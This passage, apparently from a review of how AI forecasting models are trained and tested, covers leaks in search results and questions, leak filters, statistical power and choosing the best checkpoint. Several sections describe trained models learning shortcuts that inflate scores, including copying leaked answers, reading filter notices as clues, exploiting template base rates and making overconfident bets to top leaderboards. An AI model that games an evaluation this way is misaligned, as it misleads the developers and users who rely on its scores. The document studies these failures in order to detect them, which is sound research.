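An example with invented numbers shows why the habit would be harmful. Suppose a model sometimes finds a page that presents the event as settled. In leaky backtests, these pages were written after the event and are right 95% of the time. In live use, they can only be rumours or premature reports, and are right 60% of the time. The table gives the expected Brier score on questions where the model finds such a page.

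| | Cautious model, forecasts 0.6 | Model trained on leaky search, forecasts 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky backtest | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Live use | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Training improves the backtest score and makes live forecasts worse. Comparing the same model before and after training would not reveal this if both tests used the leaky search.

The closest experimental evidence concerns leaks in the questions themselves. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 machine-written questions, many of which contained their own answers, and the model became worse at forecasting. Training on the same number of questions without the leaks made it better. They suggest that the leaks had taught the model a shortcut that didn't work on clean validation questions. A model trained on leaked search results might fail in the same way, but that won't be established until someone trains two copies of a model,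 one with leaky search and one with clean search, and tests both on live questions.

Training can also change how much a model searches. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on records of a larger model's research in Forecast-Dojo, and its average number of tool calls per forecast rose from 1.4 to 3.7. This is probably a real improvement in a clean archive, but with a leaky search engine the same change would give the trained model more chances to find the answer.

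Turtel and colleagues screened their test questions for leaked information but describe no such screening of their training prompts. Their news headlines came from a commercial search service, Exa.ai, which could have dates wrong. They therefore had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines with information from after the as-of date, and dropped the affected questions from the test set. Any leaks in the training prompts probably did not inflate the reported result, since a model that learned to rely on leaks should do worse on a clean test. They would matter if o3 missed many leaks in the test set, because the model could then use what it had learned to raise its score.

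### How a leak filter can bias the test

A tester can keep the question and remove only the leaking page. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can make a forecaster look better than it is. Suppose an article in March called a merger likely, and the newspaper updated it in June when the merger collapsed. A forecaster in March would have read the original and perhaps said 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. The backtest has only the June version, which the filter removes, so the model forecasts 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. The model scores better because it never had the misleading March version.

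The same filter also removes updated articles whose original versions supported the correct forecast, which makes the forecaster look worse. But journalists have more reason to rewrite an article that events have contradicted, so the two effects may well not cancel out.

A filter that compares each page with the true outcome, like the one in *Agentic Time Machine*, creates another bias because it tends to remove correct predictions and leave wrong ones. When the question was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, the filter blocked *Variety*'s predictions because they correctly included the film, even though they were published before the announcement. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would have looked less like a leak. In this case the agent found similar predictions elsewhere, but it had to search more.

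Chai and colleagues chose to block too much rather than too little. They checked 150 page visits by hand and found that the filter had caught all 41 leaks, but about a quarter of the pages it blocked were safe. Among 150 search results, it missed 2 of 26 leaks. One of the missed results was dated 2019, but its preview named the film *Hoppers* at the top of the March 2026 box office, which was the answer to the forecasting question.

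Their filter was built for testing, and using it for training would probably give the model a new shortcut. When the filter blocks a page, the agent gets a notice that access is restricted. If it blocks pages with correct predictions more often, the notice is evidence about the outcome, and a model rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to use it.

Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by hiding the question and the answer from the model that reviews pages. The model checks only whether the text was public by the as-of date, so it lets old predictions through whether or not they came true. It withheld 16% of the roughly 300,000 results it reviewed, even though Google had already applied a date limit. Agents get the same error for a withheld page as for a broken link, so they cannot tell from the error that a page was withheld. But the review cannot recover the earlier version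 of an edited article, so Paleka and colleagues' objection still applies. Wikipedia is an exception because it keeps every revision, and Wang and colleagues substitute the last one from before the as-of date.

### Archives, gaps and saved pages

Searching a fixed archive avoids most of these difficulties. Chandak and colleagues used an archive of about a million articles from 60 sources, taken from monthly snapshots of CC-News, a public collection of news pages gathered by Common Crawl. OpenForecaster's one-month gap between the latest article and the resolution date also protects against dates that are a few days or weeks wrong, but it discards the latest news, which is often the most useful. Search still raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models they tested. Because of the gap, these results measure forecasts made with month-old news and are weak evidence of how well the model would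 do the day before an event.

When FutureSearch asks a question, its research agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses and store the pages' contents, which the company later uses to train and test its forecasters. This preserves datasets, government filings and analysts' reports that a news archive would miss. It is also expensive, since a set of 1,500 questions needs about 15 million addresses, and nobody can build such a collection for a date that has passed. Wang and colleagues add that FutureSearch's published system still orders the saved pages with live Google search, so the ranking may reflect information from after the question was asked, a weakness that its developers acknowledge.

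To remove hindsight from the ranking, Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or an older embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can find similar ones. Both may find worse evidence than a modern search engine. Wang and colleagues use word matching and count word frequencies only in documents from before the as-of date.

### Forecast-Dojo and replayable environments

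Forecast-Dojo contains 1,568 Polymarket events and a fixed archive of 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. The events are split by date into 1,338 for training and 230 for testing, and AlphaBet was tested on those 230. An agent forecasts each event on a fixed series of dates, and on each date it can search and read only articles whose archive date is that day or earlier. The environment hides the outcome, scores the forecast and can replay the same date for another model or another round of training.

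An event with n eligible days gets about √n forecast dates, but never fewer than 3 or more than 10, so one with 36 eligible days gets 6. The program spreads them over the event's life, favouring days when the market price moved or newspapers published a lot. It schedules no forecasts in the last two days before the market closes, because reports may already reveal the result and time zones make the dates ambiguous.

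Because the search tool removes later articles before it ranks the rest, the agent sees no gaps where the removed articles would have been. The embedding model that ranks the articles dates from 2025, so it cannot have learned which events of spring 2026 would matter.

The weak point is how articles are dated. Ye and colleagues used the publication date for 58.6% of them, the modification date for 28.3%, and the date Common Crawl saved the page for the remaining 13.1%. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on Monday, rewrites it on Wednesday without updating the date, and the crawler saves it on Thursday. Forecast-Dojo would then show Wednesday's text to an agent forecasting on Monday. Wang and colleagues use the date the page was saved for all their news pages. This prevents later text from leaking, but their agents would have to wait until Thursday for Monday's news.

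As a second safeguard, Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check the 15 most relevant articles for each event and dropped events with signs of leakage. The model did not have the recorded outcome, so it could not favour articles that agreed with that outcome. But an agent can make up to 400 tool calls per forecast, so it may well reach articles outside those 15.

*FutureSim* (2026) also replays events in order, but its agents decide when to move to the next date. This makes it a more natural test of how an agent manages its research over time. Forecast-Dojo's fixed dates make it easier to compare two versions of a model, because both forecast from the same archive on the same day.

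### Why an archive score may not match live performance

An agent in live use can reach company announcements, regulators' pages and fresh data that a news archive lacks. *FutureSim* describes its scores as a lower bound on what models can do, since a better archive or better tools could raise them. To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues gave models the same 287 questions with different kinds of search. The table shows some of their results, converted to ordinary Brier scores.

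| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

Across all eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that both sources gave together. Screened web search did slightly better than the archive for every model, by at most 0.012. That advantage seems more likely to come from useful extra pages than from leaks that the reviewer missed, because a more careful second review of about 3,000 pages found that the first had missed later information in only 0.5% of them.

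The effect varied widely by subject. Adding the web made little difference for finance and economics, where newspapers cover the scheduled announcements closely. It helped much more in technology, health and culture, where questions are often about whether a product, drug approval or film will arrive on time. A developer who trains a model with only a news archive may therefore underestimate how well it can forecast those subjects, and the model gets no practice with the sources it would need.

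An archive can also make forecasting look easier than it is. Ye and colleagues kept only events for which Claude Opus 4.6 judged the archived evidence sufficient. This filter and the leak check reduced the test set from 378 events to 230. Users of a live system also ask about poorly covered events. FutureSearch's stored pages make the task easier too, because other agents have already done much of the work of finding them. However, live search may turn up crowd forecasts that an archive or filter excludes, and a model can copy those.

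Chai and colleagues compared filtered backtests with live results and found a correlation of 0.92. The comparison has 11 points, but they come from only five systems, four of them built on GPT-5.4, and the live scores come from a single week. This is encouraging evidence that filtered backtests can be used to tell strong systems from weak ones, but it is not enough to show that a gain of a few hundredths in a backtest would also appear in live use.

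## Questions that give away their answers, and learning the habits of a question set

A question can give away its answer even if the model has never read about the outcome and its search tool returns nothing from after the as-of date. Researchers choose the questions for a backtest, and sometimes write them, after the events, so the choice and wording can depend on what happened.

### Deducing the answer from the test

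Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It can't be settled as No until 2036, so if a backtest in 2024 already has an answer, that answer is almost certainly Yes. They call this logical leakage. It can also reveal that the answer is No. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question is part of a 2025 backtest can rule out Yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

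The Sudan question shows a fault in the data Halawi and colleagues compiled in 2024. They selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 but did not remove those with later deadlines. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so they could be answered without forecasting. In PROPHET, a benchmark by Tao and colleagues whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

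Even these small shares matter, because the gains from training are also small. Suppose a model would have given 0.5 to each of these questions without using the giveaway, but learns to give the right answer with certainty. Its average Brier score improves by 0.038 × 0.25, or about 0.01, on the first set and by 0.025 on the second. The second improvement equals the entire gain of Turtel and colleagues' first trained model. The real effect could be larger, because events that happen years before a deadline are often surprises, on which forecasts made without the giveaway score badly.

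An untrained model can make this deduction only if it knows that it is being backtested and roughly when the backtest is taking place. A trained model may not need the deduction, because if nearly every training question with a distant deadline resolved Yes, the reward favours high probabilities on such questions, and the model can learn to give them without representing the reason. The pattern doesn't hold in live use, where people also ask about events that never happen.

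Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if testers could by now have verified every possible answer. This means selecting questions by deadline rather than by resolution date. A test built in January 2024 would keep a question about war in Sudan before December 2023 and drop one with a 2036 deadline, whatever had happened there. The resulting test is smaller and has fewer long-range questions.

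The dates attached to a question can also leak its answer. If a market was due to close in December and its record shows that it closed in March, something probably happened in March. For this reason, collingray's *forecasting*, a dataset of questions from Metaculus and Manifold, always gives the scheduled closing date and describes it as safe to show to a model. This avoids that leak, but if a developer then keeps only resolved questions, a scheduled date far in the future gives away the answer again, because the question must have resolved early.

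### Questions written from the news

Forecasting sites have too few human-written questions for large training runs, so developers have language models write more from news articles that already contain the answers. Paleka and colleagues examined a benchmark that Dai and colleagues built this way from daily news.

Newspapers mostly report things that happened. They mention that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. A yes-or-no question written from an article therefore tends to have the answer Yes, and its details often give that away. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near 0, since every added detail makes the event less likely, but a forecaster who knows where the question came from would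 put it near 1, because nobody would ask about that block unless something had happened there. The sensible forecaster gets a Brier score of about 1 and the other gets about 0 (lower is better), so rewards based on such questions train a model away from good forecasting. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective.

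News coverage also affects which questions are left out. When a company shuts down early in the year, journalists soon stop writing about it. A model that writes questions from later articles is therefore unlikely to write one about the company's third-quarter revenue, which was zero. A forecaster could easily have been asked that question the year before. A backtest that lacks such cases makes companies look safer than they were.

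Dai and colleagues tried to correct the lean towards Yes by adding slightly altered questions whose answers are the opposite of the originals'. This balances the Yes and No answers, but the questions remain just as specific, and a model might learn to tell an original from an altered version.

Paleka and colleagues measured how much the wording gives away by training a classifier to predict answers from only the question text and any answer options. They used DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, too early for its training data to include the events. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time. For questions with four options, the classifier had to pick the right letter.

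| Questions | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, from news | 50% (yes-or-no) or 25% (four options) | About 80% |
| New ones made by the same method with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |

The paper is inconsistent about the first row. Its main text reports over 80% on yes-or-no questions, and its appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options. Either result would be far above chance.

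A classifier can beat chance even on questions that don't leak their answers, because the wording also carries legitimate information. It can learn, for instance, that parliaments rarely pass a bill within a month of its introduction. Such patterns may explain the modest results on Manifold and Metaculus, but they seem unlikely to explain 80% accuracy from a small model that is three years out of date and was given no news.

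### OpenForecaster's filters

Chandak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tried to remove these giveaways before training OpenForecaster. Most of their questions are free-form, which avoids the lean towards Yes, but a "who" question can still contain the name that answers it.

They started with 248,321 English-language articles from *Forbes*, CNN, the *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and the *Irish Times*. DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions from each article, each with background, a rule for resolving it and a short answer taken word for word from the article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checked that the article supported the answer, that the question was about the future, and that the answer was unambiguous and available by the publication date. When several questions from one article passed, Llama-4-Maverick chose the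 best.

More than 40% of the questions selected at this point contained their own answer, although the instructions forbade it. Llama-4-Maverick handled about 90% of these cases by rewriting the offending passages in more general words or rejecting the question. A simple text search for the answer found the rest.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Writing three questions per article | – | 744,963 |
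| Checking validity | 449,689 | 295,274 |
| Choosing the best question per article | 138,014 | 157,260 |
| Rewriting or removing leaks | 6,760 | 150,500 |
| Filtering by answer type, mainly to remove numbers | 88,221 | 62,279 |
| Keeping those that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 10,096 | 52,183 |

The filters discarded about 90% of the candidates (93% by these counts), but very few because of leaks, since rewriting saved most of the leaky ones. FutureSearch, whose agents write questions about events that are still open, discarded 89% of its candidates, keeping 1,499 of 14,073. High discard rates therefore seem to reflect how often language models write poor questions, whether or not the answer is already known.

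To find out whether the filters helped, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings.

| Training questions | Filters | Result on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | None | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 | Leak removal only | Better than before training |
| 10,000, all from *Forbes* | All | Better accuracy and Brier score than with leak removal only |

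The fully filtered version needed a third of the data and a third of the training steps. The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that leaks do harm. The third row is harder to interpret, because *Forbes* may have been a better source of questions. The validation set is also too small to detect small differences reliably. *Pitfalls* had warned that leaks could make a forecaster look better than it was, but here they made it worse. *Curating the Future*, the later version of the OpenForecaster paper, highlights this result in its abstract.

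A model can get worse because questions that contain their answers reward it for copying a name from the text and being sure of it. On a clean question, the names in the text are usually wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model is right 20% of the time but claims 95%. On the free-form score, where higher is better, it can expect

0.2 × (1 − 0.05²) − 0.8 × 0.95² ≈ −0.52

A model that honestly stated a probability of 20% would have an expected score of +0.04. Leaks in the training questions therefore lower the score on a clean test. If the same faulty pipeline also writes the test questions, copying the leaked answers works on the test too, and the score goes up.

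A text search for the answer misses hints that don't state it. For example, the background to the question about Ukraine's next prime minister mentions that parliament is scheduled to vote. The model's articles stop a month before that July vote, when the vote may not have been public knowledge. Someone forecasting in June might have had to foresee the vacancy as well as the successor. Every model in the test gets the same hint, so it should affect comparisons between models less than estimates of how well any of them would do in live use.

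### Learning the base rate

Even without a leak, training can also raise a score by teaching the model patterns that the training and test questions share but that questions in live use lack. The simplest such pattern is the base rate.

Mantic's post for Thinking Machines shows how much a base rate is worth. On its test questions, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and a constant forecast of 18.8% scores 22.3. The post does not give the share of questions that ended in Yes, but these figures imply it. The Metaculus baseline score for one question is

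100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast of 18.8% therefore earns 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.812) = 70.0 when the answer is No, and 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.188) = −141.1 when it is Yes. If a share s of the questions ended in Yes, the average is

70.0 × (1 − s) − 141.1 × s = 22.3

which gives s = 47.7 / 211.1, or about 23%. The figure of 18.8% was the Yes share in the previous tournament, so a forecaster could have known it in advance. Knowing the exact share would have added less than one point.

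Giving every question the same forecast, without reading any of them, thus earns 22 points, about three times the 7.2 points that Mantic's model gained from training. The untrained model already scored 38.6, far above the constant forecast, so this comparison does not show that the gain came from the base rate. But if the untrained model still gave Yes too much probability on average, training could have added points just by lowering its forecasts. Only splitting the gain into base rate and discrimination would show how many.

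Learning a base rate is legitimate, since most events that people ask about do not happen by the deadline and a good forecaster allows for this. But the share that do happen depends on who wrote the questions and how they set the deadlines, as well as on the world. Suppose a model has learned to expect 23% of questions to resolve Yes, but half of a user's questions do. When the evidence favours neither side, the model predicts 0.23 where 0.5 would be right. Its expected Brier score on such questions is 0.25 + 0.27², or about 0.32, compared with 0.25 if it had never learned the base rate and had predicted 0.5.

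Developers can also change the share by accident. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a model trained for a different task, predicting whether training on particular data will make a language model misaligned. Misalignment occurred in 26% of the available cases. One version was trained on reasoning texts that had passed a selection step. Because the untrained model predicted misalignment too rarely, only 34% of the cases where it occurred yielded an acceptable text, compared with 87% of the others. Positive cases therefore fell to 12% of the training set. The paper concludes that a model trained on this set will predict misalignment too rarely "regardless of how good its reasoning is". The same distortion could affect models that learn to forecast world events by imitation, whenever developers select examples by whether the forecast was right. Chai and colleagues avoided it by ignoring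 whether the final forecast was correct when they chose research records for their model to imitate.

### Learning templates and topics

A model can learn a separate base rate for each type of question, which helps more than learning one overall rate. ForecastBench gives models many chances to do this because programs generate many of its questions from templates. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of its question bank from 2024.

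| Source | Questions | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of conflicts | 3,220 | Whether a type of event, such as riots, will become more frequent in a country |
| Polymarket | 914 | Various; 468 concern sport |
| Metaculus | 722 | Various; 172 concern science and technology |
| Yahoo Finance | 509 | Whether a share price will be higher on a later date |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Mostly whether a vaccine will exist, a chess rating will rise or a swimming record will stand |
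| Manifold | 372 | Various |
| FRED, a database of economic statistics | 166 | Whether an economic or financial series will have risen |
| DBnomics, another statistical database | 52 | Whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 19 | Various |
| Total | 6,402 | |

Half of the questions in the bank came from the conflict database, and they all follow one of two templates. The first asks whether a country will have more events of a given type in a 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. The second asks whether the number of events will be more than ten times the sum of that average and one, which should almost never happen.

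Questions from the first template also tend to resolve to No in many countries. Suppose a country has one riot every five months on average, at random times. Its monthly average is 0.2, so a single riot is enough for a Yes, but the chance of at least one riot in a given month is only 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. Where violence comes in bursts, a few bad months raise the average and most months fall below it. A model can learn this pattern from rewards without learning anything about the countries. The lesson is correct and even useful for counts of rare events, but it doesn't help the model judge whether a ceasefire will hold.

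ForecastBench draws its tests from the bank, so a source with half of the bank's questions does not necessarily supply half of the score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a version in which each round has 250 template questions and 250 questions from prediction platforms. The benchmark averages the scores for each group separately and gives the two averages equal weight. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found the same split and the same nine sources in August 2026. The template questions therefore still supply half of the overall score, though conflict questions no longer dominate it the way the old bank might suggest.

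The other half has its own regularities. Dominus found that half of the platform questions had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so traders considered them nearly settled. A model could do well on these by learning to trust one-sided evidence, which may be a bad habit on more uncertain questions.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the types of template question and their data sources are now public, so developers can "teach to the test". Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in this criticism, but anyone can check that the templates are public. The article gives no evidence that any particular developer has trained on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, announced updated template questions for the autumn. The new templates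 would be a useful test, because a model that had learned only the old ones should lose some of its advantage.

Researchers who reuse ForecastBench's questions can end up with a different mix of platform and template questions. The test set in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) contains 243 platform questions and 1,344 template questions from May to July 2026, so 85% come from templates. The paper's training set has equal numbers of both. A plain average over the test set would mostly measure performance on templates, so a model could improve its average while getting worse at questions about one-off events.

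Topics create a similar problem. Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold users ask about their own lives, including whether they will go to the gym. Chai and colleagues tested their model only on Polymarket questions that opened after training ended. This rules out direct overlap, but Polymarket also supplied some of the training questions, so the model could still have learned which kinds of events traders there like to ask about and how they usually end.

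### Tests for learned habits

A developer can run a question-only classifier on any dataset. It should use the same training and test questions as the forecaster but see no articles. If its Brier score is close to the trained forecaster's, good scores on the test depend more on wording and topic than on the use of evidence. Deleting every question the classifier answers correctly would be a mistake, because it would remove not only the questions that give away their answers but also ordinary events that turn out as expected, and leave a test made up mostly of surprises.

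A constant forecast is an even simpler comparison. The constant should come from earlier questions, as Mantic's 18.8% did, because a real forecaster could not know what share of the test questions will resolve Yes. But a single constant is too weak a comparison for a question set with templates. Suppose half of the questions follow a template that resolves Yes 5% of the time, and the other half follow one that resolves Yes 95% of the time. The overall base rate is 50%, so the constant forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who knows only the two template rates gets 0.0475. A developer who compared a model only with the constant could therefore mistake knowledge of those two rates for a great deal of forecasting skill.

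Reversing the questions can expose a lean towards one answer. If a question asks whether an event will happen, the reversed version asks whether it will fail to happen, and a consistent forecaster changes p to 1 − p. The Brier score stays the same, because

((1 − p) − (1 − y))² = (p − y)²

A model that always outputs 0.2 does not pass, because it scores 0.16 on a set where 20% of the answers are Yes and 0.52 on the reversed set.

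Chandak and colleagues ran related checks on questions about events up to 2028, measuring how much a trader could gain from a model's contradictory forecasts. After training, contradictions between reworded versions of a question fell by 33%, but contradictions between a question and its negation rose by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. The average across all ten types of check fell by 15%. The result for rewording suggests that the trained model depends less on exact phrasing. The result for negation could come from a learned bias towards No regardless of the question, but a bias towards Yes would have the same effect, and the measure does not distinguish the two.

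Reversal can detect whether a model has learned that the answer is usually No, but not whether it has learned that things usually stay as they are. A model with the second habit would give a low probability to a change of government and a high one to no change, and pass the test perfectly. Detecting that habit requires questions from a set in which change is more common.

Finally, developers can take test questions from sources the model did not see in training. Chandak and colleagues trained on the five news outlets listed above, chose their settings with questions from *The Guardian*, and tested on Al Jazeera, *Time*, *The Independent*, Fox News and NDTV. The gain on the test therefore cannot come from habits peculiar to *Forbes* or CNN. It could still come from habits of the question-writing method, which was largely the same for training and testing, although a stronger model wrote the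 test questions. In the training data, for example, 45% of the answers are names of people and 20% are places. Questions by other writers are a stricter check, and on 86 questions from FutureX the trained model was more accurate than much larger models.

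## Chance, correlated events and choosing the best result

A model that has learned no shortcuts can still score well by luck, because each event happens only once. If a model's Brier score improves by 0.01, its developer therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce an improvement that large.

### How many questions a gain needs

Suppose that two models forecast the same questions. For each question, the tester subtracts one model's Brier score from the other's. The average of these differences estimates the gain, and their standard deviation (SD) shows how much they vary from question to question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the number of questions that a comparison needs. With one forecast per model and question, the formula comes to

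n = (2.8 × SD / difference)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

With a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a gain of 0.01 requires about 3,100 questions. Detecting a gain half that size requires four times as many, and detecting a gain of 0.025 requires about 500.

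The SD of 0.2 is an assumption. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show what it depends on. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b to an event with true probability q, the SD of the difference between their scores is

2 × |a − b| × √(q(1 − q))

For an event with even odds, this is the distance between the two forecasts. An SD of 0.2 therefore fits two models that typically disagree by 20 percentage points about such events. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume 15 points and test only for an improvement, not for a difference in either direction, so they need 1,392 questions to detect a gain of 0.01.

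The SD varies across published comparisons. The significance levels that Turtel and colleagues report for their two best models against OpenAI's o1 imply an SD of roughly 0.17 to 0.21. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) found an SD of only 0.05 to 0.12 when they compared the forecasts of groups of three models before and after the models read each other's reasoning. With an SD of 0.05, about 200 questions are enough to detect a gain of 0.01. The assumed SD of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for comparing two unrelated models, but comparing a model before and after training may take fewer questions if training changes its forecasts only a little.

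Comparing two models takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones. The confidence interval around the best Brier score in Turtel and colleagues, 0.178 to 0.203, implies that a single model's score varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If each model answered a separate set of questions, their variances would add, and detecting a gain of 0.01 would take about 8,000 questions per model.

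### Questions that share an event

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If twenty questions depend on one election, a model that misjudges the election may do badly on all of them. The number of questions then has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per event and ρ is the correlation between the score differences of two questions about the same event. With 20 questions per event and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 3,100 questions become about 9,100, spread over some 455 events.

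Writing more questions about the same events soon stops helping. However many there are, they can't be worth more independent questions than the number of events divided by ρ, the correlation between questions about the same event. If ρ is 0.1, questions about a hundred events are worth at most 1,000 independent questions.

Correlation between the differences in the two models' scores matters here, not correlation between the outcomes. If both models gave the winning candidate a 60% chance, the election result affects both scores in much the same way, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. The problem is worst when the models' forecasts for the election itself differed.

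Miller measured the effect of such grouping on ordinary knowledge tests. One reading test asked several questions about each passage, and its correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The test would therefore need about nine times as many questions to be as precise as it first looked.

Testers can allow for grouping with a bootstrap. In the simple version, a program randomly draws questions from the test set, with repeats allowed, to make a new set of the same size, then computes the average difference between the models. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In the grouped version, the program draws whole events, each with all its questions. If a surprise affected twenty questions about one event, they are all drawn or left out together, so the surprise counts as a single chance event.

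This correction works poorly when there are few events. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites statistical work showing that intervals from resampled groups are too narrow when there are few groups. The tester also has to decide what counts as one event. Two prediction markets on the same war may have separate entries in a database, and a bootstrap that treats them as separate events will overstate the precision.

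### What the published tests can detect

Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models with o1 on 1,265 questions. Their best model, which combines seven forecasts, beat o1 by 0.011, which was significant at the 5% level. The other model beat o1 by 0.010, which was not. The two models' scores differ by only 0.002, so these results don't show that one training method works and the other doesn't. If the per-question differences in score have an SD of 0.2, a test of this size reliably detects average differences of about 0.016 or more. If the real lead over o1 were 0.011, only about half of such tests would find it significant.

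They used paired tests but do not mention grouping questions by event. If each event had five questions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard error would grow by 18%, and the lead of 0.011 would no longer be significant. The gain of 0.025 over the untrained model would still be significant by a wide margin.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. Here, a difference has to reach about 0.011 to be significant. If the real lead were 0.005, every significant result in the model's favour would show a lead at least twice that size.

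Mantic's post for Thinking Machines gives no confidence intervals in its text. Schneider and Schramm used the same Metaculus tournament and counted 202 resolved yes-or-no questions, so Mantic's test can have no more than that. They calculate that a test of 202 questions can reliably detect log-score differences of 0.023 to 0.061, or about 3 to 9 points on Metaculus's scale, depending on how much the forecasts change. Mantic's gain of 7.2 points from training is therefore probably more than luck, unless training changed the forecasts much more than deliberation did in the other study. Mantic calls the trained model's lead over Gemini 3 Pro marginal, and it is probably too small for this test to establish.

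AlphaBet's test has 797 forecasts but only 230 events. Ye and colleagues resampled whole events, keeping each event's forecast dates together. The resulting interval for the multi-outcome Brier score was 0.685 to 0.777 before training and 0.574 to 0.677 after it. These intervals are wide but do not overlap, which is good evidence of a real gain. AlphaBet's score of 0.626 is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624, but this is not good evidence that the two are equal, because a gap of a few hundredths in either direction could easily go undetected.

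The same 230 events are enough to detect much smaller differences when the forecasts are closely related. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra two sets of articles about each event, one found by the untrained model and one by AlphaBet. It scored 0.623 with the untrained model's articles and 0.612 with AlphaBet's. The interval around the 0.612 score alone runs from 0.566 to 0.659, yet the paired difference of 0.011 was significant.

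### How a bold guess can win

Correlated events can also reward overconfidence. Suppose two candidates have even odds in an election, and every question in a test resolves Yes if one wins and No if the other does. A forecaster that gives every question a 50% probability gets a Brier score of 0.25. If it instead forecasts as though one candidate were certain to win, it scores 0 when that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. This beats the 50% forecast half the time, although the expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad.

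With 100 independent toss-ups, the committed forecaster would need more than 75 correct guesses to win, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

Paleka and colleagues give a milder example. A hidden coin determines whether a series of visible coins lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. One forecaster always says 2/3, one always says 1/3, and an honest one says 1/2. In a long series, the honest forecaster gets an average log score of −0.69 (higher is better). The forecaster whose probability matches the hidden coin's result gets −0.64, and the other gets −0.87. The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never comes first.

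This can happen without any model gambling deliberately. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025. If some models strongly favour a Republican win and others a Democratic one, the group that is right about the election will rank at the top. A developer who then picks the top model has probably picked an overconfident one that happened to be right.

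Some people gamble deliberately in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" and weighed the chance that a set of answers was right against the number of rivals likely to give similar ones. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes a contestant who modelled what competitors would submit and then optimised against them. It also describes a 2007 analysis by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which found that when two forecasters each want to outrank the other on a single event, both typically do best by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Later work cited in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) found that when a contest covers several events, contestants may still exaggerate on some of them.

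*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests replacing prizes for the top places with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets, so that contestants try to maximise their expected score. But the paper concedes that forecasters may value the reputation a high rank brings more than the prize, and that they can choose which results to publicise. AI developers are in a similar position, since first place on a leaderboard attracts attention that honest forecasts finishing second do not.

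Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make consistent bets of this kind, because their forecasts often contradict each other. Training that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does, should still make a model's results depend more on luck.

### The best of several results

A training run produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but each one's measured Brier score has an independent random error with an SD of 0.006, which is about right for a test of 1,265 questions. The one with the best score will look about 0.009 better than it is. That is almost as large as the lead over o1 that Turtel and colleagues report.

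Choosing the best result exaggerates performance most when the results' errors are independent. Checkpoints from one run make similar forecasts, so the same lucky outcomes help all of them and the exaggeration is smaller. The table shows the average exaggeration with and without this correlation.

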